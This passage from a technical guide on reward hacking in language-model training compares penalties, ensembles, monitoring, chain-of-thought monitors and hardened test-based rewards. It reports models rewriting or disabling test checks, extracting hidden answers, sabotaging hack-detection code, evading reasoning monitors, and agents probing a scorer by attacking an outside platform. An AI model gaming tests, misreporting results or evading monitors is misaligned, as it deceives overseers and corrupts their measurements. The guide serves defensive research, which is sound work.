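Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the others. The comparison favours pessimism because the team tuned β but not n, so a developer who can tune n well may gain little from switching. Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences they found are not statistically significant, and suggest that pessimism may help more when outputs vary in quality instead of being right or wrong.

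### Long tasks and the states a policy visits

Small changes in a policy's actions can accumulate over many steps. For example, a controller might move a level up or down by one unit at each step. If the reference policy moves it up with probability 0.50 and the optimised policy does so with probability 0.55, the KL divergence between their action distributions is only about 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, though, the optimised policy's level is on average 100 units higher, more than three standard deviations above the reference policy's mean.

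*Correlated Proxies* therefore measures divergence between policies' occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions they visit. Its test for reward hacking compares the trained policy's true reward with the reference policy's. The test also depends on the reference policy's occupancy measure, because the proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that policy visits. In the traffic simulation, that correlation holds for normal driving but fails once a car stops on the slip road.

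The definition leads to a guarantee. If ρ is the correlation, σ denotes a standard deviation under the reference policy, and Δ is the change in average reward, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward is 0.7, and training raises the proxy by two standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.58 standard deviations. If χ² is 8, the lower bound is slightly negative, so an increase is no longer guaranteed. A developer can apply the bound after training, but needs some trusted scores to estimate ρ.

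The researchers tested penalties in simulations from Pan and colleagues' work and on a language model. These are the median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
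| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The glucose result is the best evidence for measuring divergence over states rather than actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising KL divergence on actions brought no improvement there, but the χ² penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, so preventing reward hacking can mean giving up most of the possible improvement.

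For a chatbot that writes one response, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent, so the language-model row compares only χ² with KL. The gap of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs that used the KL penalty. On longer tasks, developers can't calculate the occupancy divergence directly, so they must train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They also need a trusted reward to choose the coefficient, as the researchers did.

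### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble uses several reward models to score each output, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a proxy on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways. In the example below, four models give a flawed output 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a sound output 1.8:

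| Rule | Combined score | Flawed output | Sound output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the scores | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Worst case | Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Average minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The mean still selects the flawed output, while the two conservative rules select the sound one.

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion and, in most experiments, proxies with 44 million. Under best-of-n with n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single proxy, or about 75% when the team had flipped a quarter of the labels. Neither conservative rule showed overoptimisation under best-of-n, but averaging the proxies' rewards did when labels were flipped. Under reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding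 a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and its final gold reward was considerably lower.

These results probably overstate how much ensembles help when the labels come from people. The gold model supplied the labels and the added noise was random, so the labels contained no systematic bias for all five proxies to learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. The team pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. For each task and size, all 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs from a set of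 16 more than half the time on the two tasks with human preferences.

Reward models from the same pretraining run gave overly high scores to outputs selected using one another. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were therefore more reliable than ensembles whose members differed only in later training, and both did better than a single model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because every member of the ensemble rewarded the same faults. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers.

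Adding models to the ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. If half the variance of each model's error is shared by all of them, averaging five models reduces the total error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. The uncertainty penalty has no effect on the shared part, because it depends only on how much the models disagree.

Combining scores also requires a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula leaves arbitrary. Without one, the lowest or median score would be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. They found that taking the lowest score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation, so a developer should test the rule for combining scores as well as the ensemble.

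Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one, and pretraining them separately takes far more. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises designs that need less computation, including several scoring layers on one shared network, small trainable additions to a shared network (LoRA), and averaging the models' parameters. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted hacking better than shared networks with separate scoring layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even LoRA ensembles need extra memory and computation, and proposes estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model. The less computation an ensemble needs, the more its members have in common, and so the more errors they are likely to share.

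### Bounded and reshaped rewards

A developer can also clip the reward to a fixed range or pass it through a function that flattens at high scores. If the range has width B, the exponential tilt can change the relative odds of two outputs by a factor of at most e^(B/β). Clipping the earlier flawed output's advantage from 5 points to 1 reduces its share at β = 0.5 from 96% to 0.7%. Lowering β to 0.1 brings the share back to 96%, so clipping works only together with a limit on optimisation pressure. Clipping also removes the incentive to improve beyond the cap. In best-of-n, reshaping that preserves the order of the scores has no effect, because the same output still scores highest.

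### Why a limit depends on the optimiser

Wahi compares three optimisers on a problem small enough to solve exactly. It is a single author's illustration and involves no language-model experiments. There are five possible outputs and two proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
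| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The optimisers are the exponential tilt, best-of-n, and a restricted family of distributions that stands in for changing a prompt. The average true reward starts at 0.31:

| Optimiser | Proxy A, best setting | Proxy A, strongest setting | Proxy B, strongest setting |
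|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β down to 0.05 | 0.67, near β = 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, n up to 4,096 | 0.68, at n = 8 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Restricted prompt changes | 0.61, near the strongest setting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, best-of-n needs a strict cap because it ends up returning output e almost every time. The prompt family can't concentrate that much on one output, so its built-in restriction is nearly enough. With proxy B, that restriction gives no protection, and every optimiser does best by leaving the policy unchanged. The prompt family reduces the true reward to 0.04 after moving only 0.44 nats, whereas best-of-n with proxy A reaches its peak true reward at 1.1 nats. A KL limit chosen for one proxy could therefore allow a severe loss of true reward with another.

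Real prompts don't follow Wahi's formula, and five outputs can't show how often such failures occur in practice. But the example shows why developers should set the limit using the proxy and optimiser they plan to use.

### Choosing a tool

Developers can combine these tools, as Coste and colleagues did with an ensemble and a small KL penalty. The kind of error they expect is the best guide to where to start:

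| Expected error | Suitable tool | What it gives up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that grow as outputs become less like the training data | Early stopping or a KL penalty | Any improvement beyond the limit | The error is already common near the reference policy |
| A wrong ranking among the top samples in best-of-n | A calibrated n, or soft best-of-n | Some of the benefit of extra samples, plus the cost of trusted scores | The calibration sample contains too few top-ranked outputs |
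| Large errors on rare outputs | A χ² penalty or pessimistic selection | Rare outputs that really are excellent | The overrated outputs are common |
| Small changes in action that add up over a long task | A χ² penalty on the states visited | Sometimes most of the possible gain, plus the cost of a second network | The proxy correlates poorly with the true reward from the start |
| Errors peculiar to one reward model | An ensemble with a conservative rule and a small KL penalty | Several times the scoring cost, and good outputs on which the models disagree | All members share the error |
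| Occasional extreme scores | A bounded reward | Distinctions between outputs above the cap | Pressure is strong, or the method uses only the ranking |
| Errors that are common and shared by every available reward model | None of these; the reward itself needs to improve | The planned optimisation, until a better reward is available | – |

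## Monitoring training and updating the reward

A limit on optimisation relies on an estimate of where the proxy will fail, and the training run is the first full test of that estimate. The proxy reward can't reveal the failure because it rises on both sides of the peak. Developers therefore need to record measurements that training does not directly raise:

- an independent outcome measure, such as accuracy on questions that the reward never scores
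- human audits of the highest-scoring outputs
- the rate of each failure named before training, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones
- diversity, such as the number of different answers among 16 samples for one prompt
- KL divergence from the original policy, even if training resets its reference along the way

The log below uses invented numbers for a chatbot trained with a reward model to answer factual questions. Every 200 steps, the developer tests the chatbot on 1,000 held-out questions and has people check the 50 highest-scoring answers.

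| Step | KL in nats | Proxy reward | Correct answers | Audited answers that fail | Flattering answers | Different answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 52% | 4 of 50 | 3% | 12 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.6 | 58% | 4 of 50 | 3% | 12 |
| 400 | 9 | 1.1 | 62% | 5 of 50 | 4% | 11 |
| 600 | 15 | 1.5 | 64% | 9 of 50 | 6% | 10 |
| 800 | 23 | 1.9 | 64% | 17 of 50 | 11% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 2.4 | 61% | 28 of 50 | 19% | 5 |
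| 1,200 | 49 | 3.0 | 55% | 39 of 50 | 31% | 3 |

The careful choice is to stop the run at step 800 and return to the checkpoint from step 600. Between those steps, the proxy reward rose by 0.4 while accuracy stayed at 64%. The share of flattering answers rose from 6% to 11%, an increase of about four times the standard error of the difference. The increase in audit failures from 9 to 17 could be chance, but the increase from 5 at step 400 to 17 at step 800 is about three standard errors.

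Waiting for accuracy to fall would take much longer. The drop to 61% at step 1,000 is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the decline becomes unmistakable only at step 1,200, when most of the highest-scoring answers are bad. Writing down stopping rules before the run, such as pausing when flattery passes 10%, helps developers resist the temptation to continue while the proxy reward is rising. The outcome measure also needs some protection, because a developer who uses the same 1,000 questions to choose among dozens of runs starts to select for its errors.

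### Hacking that stops and comes back

A failure can become rarer during training and then return in a more effective form. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini with 4 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion, on medium and hard programming problems from the site LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The researchers let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to do so. Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds:

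| Phase | Approximate steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hacking | 0–10 | The models often rewrote the tests, but included checks that their own programs failed |
| Retreat | 10–25 | They mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| Successful hacking | From 25 | They replaced the tests with code that always passed |

The failed attempts earned little reward, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the first phase. Counting attempts would have revealed them at once, but the developer might then have taken the retreat as evidence that training had fixed the problem.

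The models returned to hacking when honest work earned too little. Phi-4-mini kept solving easy and medium problems honestly and never reached the third phase, the return to hacking. Llama solved fewer of these problems and did reach it. The team then capped how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 shortened the retreat from hacking in both models. Easier problems may therefore delay hacking, and the logs of any run where cheating is possible should include the number of attempts that earn reward honestly.

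### Using an internal signal to reduce the reward

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of hacking in the models' internal activity. They wrote 60 pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed mainly in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's internal state across the pairs to get a "shortcut direction", then scored each attempt by how far its internal state pointed that way. When they compared a hacking attempt with a non-hacking one, the hacking attempt scored higher about 97% of the time. For directions representing wordiness, formality and code style, the figure was 51–57%, close to guessing. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

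The team then used the score to reduce the reward r. If z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's score exceeds its group's average, the new reward for attempts with positive z is

$$r' = r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right)$$

Attempts with a below-average score keep their full reward. With α = 1, a successful hack whose score is one standard deviation above average earns 0.94 instead of 3.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. With α = 2, the same hack earns −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

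The results below use α = 2. The hacking rate comes from test problems on which the models could rewrite the tests, and the share solved comes from the same problems without that access:

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Solved | Llama-3.2: hacked | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
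| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward reduced by the formula | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Removing write access worked better than every intervention, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler. Their method is more relevant to faults that developers can't simply remove. A drawback in principle is that, at α = 2, an honest correct solution also loses its whole reward if its shortcut score is even slightly above average. But in training without write access, the method barely changed the share of problems solved.

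The experiments cover only one kind of hack and models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers found that the shortcut direction barely changed after ordinary training and after training that led to hacking, but did not report whether this held after training with the penalty. We therefore don't know how well the signal would detect the hacks that remained.

### Retraining the reward on new outputs

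When monitoring reveals a fault in a reward model, the developer can collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. These comparisons are more informative than further comparisons from the original policy. In an earlier example, a flaw found in one output in a thousand rose to 13% of outputs under the exponential tilt with β = 1. A thousand comparisons would include about 260 flawed outputs if they came from the optimised policy, but only about two if they came from the original.

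*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests how best to repeat this cycle. The researchers used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion. Each of four rounds collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They varied three choices:

| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
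| Comparisons | Pool all rounds | Highest gold reward, especially at 50–200 nats |
| Comparisons | Use the latest round, or a sample of the same size from all rounds | Better than a single round, but below pooling |
| Reward | Average the proxies' scores or their parameters | No clear gain over the latest proxy alone |
| Starting policy | Restart from the original policy | Least overoptimisation |
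| Starting policy | Start partway between the last round's initial and final policies | Improved on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover |
| Starting policy | Continue from the last round's final policy | Did not recover after overoptimising again in round two |

After a single round, the gold reward collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. Retraining on only the latest comparisons prevented this with the same amount of data, which is good evidence that fresh outputs matter. Adding older comparisons while keeping the total fixed helped only slightly, so pooling probably worked best mainly because it gave the proxy more data.

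Retraining the reward did not reliably repair a policy that had already exploited the old one. When the policy carried over from round to round, its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs became less varied. Nearly identical outputs leave reinforcement learning few alternatives to compare, which is another reason to log diversity. Restarting the policy each round avoids the problem but discards any useful behaviour it had learned, so developers who want to continue from the last policy should stop each round before the gold reward falls.

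Combining reward models was more useful with larger proxies of 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, using either the average or the lowest score from an ensemble gave results close to those of pooling. Gains for most methods shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence. A retrained reward therefore still needs a limit on optimisation.

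### Searching for the reward's errors

Developers can also look for a reward model's faults before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to produce bad responses that a target reward model scores highly. It earned

$$R_1-\lambda R_2$$

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually above 1. The formula applied only if R₁ exceeded the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and all other responses earned less. The search therefore favoured responses that the target liked and the second model disliked.

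In a test with a gold model, the search found a response with a high proxy score and a low gold score for each of 128 prompts. Ordinary overoptimisation produced such a response for only 1.3% of prompts. Against three public reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, the search succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of the responses these models overrated had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

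The team then added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than one of these bad ones, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues report that policies could then train for three times as many steps before they began to hack the reward.

Like ensembles, the method uses disagreement between reward models to find suspicious outputs, but it focuses on large disagreements. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among responses from the adversarial search, but close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary responses. Penalising small disagreements during policy training may therefore mostly add noise.

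The search will miss errors that the two reward models share. Suppose λ is 2 and both models give a bad response 2 points. The search policy earns 2 − 2 × 2 = −2, so it learns to avoid that response. If the second model instead gives the response −1, the search policy earns 2 − 2 × (−1) = 4 and learns to produce it. So when the search stops finding faults, the reward model may still have others that this method cannot find.

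Retraining has the same weakness when the labels come from one source. If labellers prefer confident answers, even wrong ones, the policy becomes more confident, the labellers prefer its new answers, and the retrained reward learns the same preference from better data. Wang and colleagues call this kind of feedback co-adaptation and argue that repeated updates often stabilise such blind spots instead of fixing them. The four-round experiment, like others that rely on a gold model, could not have detected such an error. A developer can check for it by auditing some outputs in every round with different people or a factual test, and keeping the results out of the reward.

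### Monitoring the model's reasoning

When a policy can run code or use tools, a check every few hundred steps may come too late. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, OpenAI applied continuous monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools for its most capable models. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

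Part of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may contain information that the model is trained to keep out of its final output, such as an intention to misbehave. The reasoning remains informative only if the reward doesn't depend on it. Once a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, training can raise the score by improving the model's behaviour or by making its reasoning less revealing, and the grader can't tell which has happened.

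A small calculation shows what a developer can lose. Suppose that 90% of a policy's attempts are honest and earn 0, while 10% are hacks that earn 1. A monitor that reads the reasoning detects nine out of ten hacks. The exponential tilt with β = 0.2 then gives these shares:

| Use of the monitor | Honest | Hacks it detects | Hacks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Only observes | 6% | 85% | 9% |
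| Subtracts 1 point from each hack it detects | 36% | 4% | 60% |

The penalty reduces hacking from 94% of attempts to 64%, but the monitor now detects only 6% of the hacks. The developer therefore sees hacks detected in 4% of attempts, a lower rate than before training. If the monitor only observes, the sharp rise in detected hacks gives the developer a reason to stop the run and repair the reward, which removes the incentive for both kinds of hack.

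Companies have sometimes let graders see a model's reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found that graders had read the reasoning in some of its training, but concluded that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. A small amount of exposure may therefore do little harm, but developers should log exactly what text each grader receives.

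OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's guidelines advise hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend fixing training tasks so that hacks don't earn reward, and setting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Graders can base these penalties on the model's actions without seeing its reasoning.

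Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability, which the company defines as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, was less likely to include incriminating information in it, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests.

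OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The overview does not attribute the decline to graders having seen the reasoning. Astra also reportedly has a new architecture, the looped Transformer, which reuses the same network layers. The safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further and did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Astra's decline is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rewarding reasoning, but it means that a monitor validated on one model may work less well on the next.

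Developers can test for this by giving the monitor cases in which they know the model misbehaved and recording the share it detects at each checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and OpenAI has released datasets and code that other developers can use for such tests. If the detection rate falls, developers can no longer treat a low count of detected hacks as a reason to continue the run.

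## Rewards from tests and programs for coding agents

A program that runs an agent's code and checks the result seems safer than a learned reward because a well-built test always gives the same code the same score, however long or flattering the agent's explanation is. But a test suite checks only some of the inputs that the specification covers, and an agent that can run code may be able to change the test.

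Suppose the task is to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The agent sees tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, and earns one point if its function passes all three. The designers also have hidden tests for 1900, 2028, 2100 and 2400:

| What the function returns | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
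|---|---|---|
| The answer under the full rule | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| True if the year is divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| True for 2000 and 2024 only | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| An object that counts as equal to anything | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

All four functions earn the full reward. The second contains an honest mistake and the third hard-codes the visible answers, but the hidden tests don't distinguish between them. The last function contains no leap-year rule, yet it passes the hidden tests because the comparison runs in the same process as the agent's code, so the code can affect the result.

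Random tests are an inefficient way to find errors that affect few inputs. If a function is wrong on a fraction q of inputs, k random tests all miss the error with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For example, a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is wrong in 3 years out of 400, so tests on 100 random years have a 47% chance of missing the error, while a single test on 1900 exposes it.

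Pass-or-fail rewards also make hacking more likely on hard tasks. Every passing program gets the same reward, so the exponential tilt preserves the ratio of hacks to honest solutions among them. If 1% of a policy's initial attempts are successful hacks and 30% are honest solutions, hacks make up 3% of the passes. If 0.5% are honest solutions, hacks make up 67% of the passes, and on an impossible task every pass is a hack. Under strong optimisation pressure nearly every output passes, so hacks make up about the same share of all outputs as of the passes. Developers should confirm that each training task has a solution.

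### How often models exploit the scoring

METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software and research tasks, gave an early account of the problem in frontier models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task sets, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which probably made hacking easier, but harder tasks or different agent software could also explain the gap.

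In one run, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing check. When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said its hacks did match the user's intention.

These were evaluations, so o3 received no reward for its scores. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what earned reward during training. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that models may have had chances to learn hacking strategies during training.

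More recent figures vary enormously. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, has since published independent measurements, as iAfrica reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Test | Hacking rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | About 80% of attempts | Rogero |
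| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions | Rogero |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 62.8% | iAfrica |
| Grok 4.7 | Same | 50.9% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 4.1% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Same | 0.8% | iAfrica |

The SWE-bench Pro figure is the share of successful solutions that an auditing model judged to be retrieved copies of a known fix. The other rows count different behaviour on different tasks, so only the Gray Swan rows can be compared with each other. Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios, so it is better evidence for the gap between 4% and 60% than for the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%.

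The low hacking rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models don't establish that a new training environment is safe. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. According to Rogero's summary, models that didn't hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder variants, as the calculation above would suggest. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. Two comparisons found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

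### When cheating makes a score unreadable

Cheating can also ruin the measurements that developers use to judge a model. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model the organisation had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored such attempts:

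| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its estimated time horizon would therefore be below 20 hours, about 20 hours or above 20 hours, respectively.

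Counting cheating as failure understates capability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated overstates capability if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. In Sol's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The highest estimate was well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and METR regards none of the three treatments as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

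A training reward is like the last row of the table because it gives credit for every cheat that the scorer misses. Developers who use test results to decide when to stop a run should calculate those results under all three treatments. If the results differ much, the developers can't tell whether the policy is still improving.

### What a model learns from successful hacks

Rewarding a model for hacking tests may also change its behaviour outside those tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about hacking strategies through synthetic documents or prompts. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that those strategies could exploit. The model learned to hack, and it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks.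 When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Standard training on human feedback afterwards removed the misbehaviour from ordinary chats but, as Rogero notes, not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only the chatbot would have thought the problem solved. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three mitigations that worked:

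- preventing the hacks in the first place
- using more varied situations in the later safety training
- telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. This is probably because a hack no longer breaks the instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to disobey. The experiment shows that learning to hack can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, because the team supplied the hacking strategies and chose vulnerable environments.

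Agents may go to great lengths to influence a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the automated scorer worked, and less interested in stealing answers. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. The incident doesn't show whether the agents behaved this way because their training had rewarded hacks.

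A policy can also exploit a rule without altering the scorer. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions. In 32, the rules are real regulations with later corrections removed, which reopens known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those 20 institutions in invented worlds.

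A 30-billion-parameter policy reads the rules and writes a strategy, and a second model works out the result from fixed instructions. Strategies earn more reward if they beat the best result so far. Whenever one exploits a loophole, the researchers add a patch that forbids it. On the 32 historical cases, they compared training with other searches that used the same number of attempts:

| Method | Known loopholes rediscovered | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
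|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| One large batch of samples, no training | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolving prompts, no training | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches, no training | 42.81% | 79.32% |

The matching is fairly reliable, since the model that did it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 checked pairs. Training did best, but the untrained policy could also find most of the rediscovered loopholes. Its pretraining data may have included some of them, as they come from public records. The policy was not prompted to look for loopholes, but a growing list of forbidden ones is a strong hint. The results are better evidence that models can find gaps in written rules than that training creates this ability.

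Liu and colleagues report that new patches redirected the policy towards subtler loopholes. A coding agent could similarly exploit loopholes in an incomplete specification. Isolating the scorer would not prevent this, because such solutions obey the rules as written.

### Hardening a test-based reward

The later steps below depend on the earlier ones. In the leap-year example, hidden tests were useless against the last function until the designers moved the comparison to where that function couldn't access it.

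1. **Separate the agent from the scorer.** The agent's code should run where it can't read or change the tests, the scorer or stored answers, and should return only plain data for comparison. In the three-phase hacking study, removing write access to the tests worked better than any other intervention. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own models, compared a standard setup with a stricter one on the benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting fell from 91.2% to 82.0%, so about a tenth of its passes disappeared.

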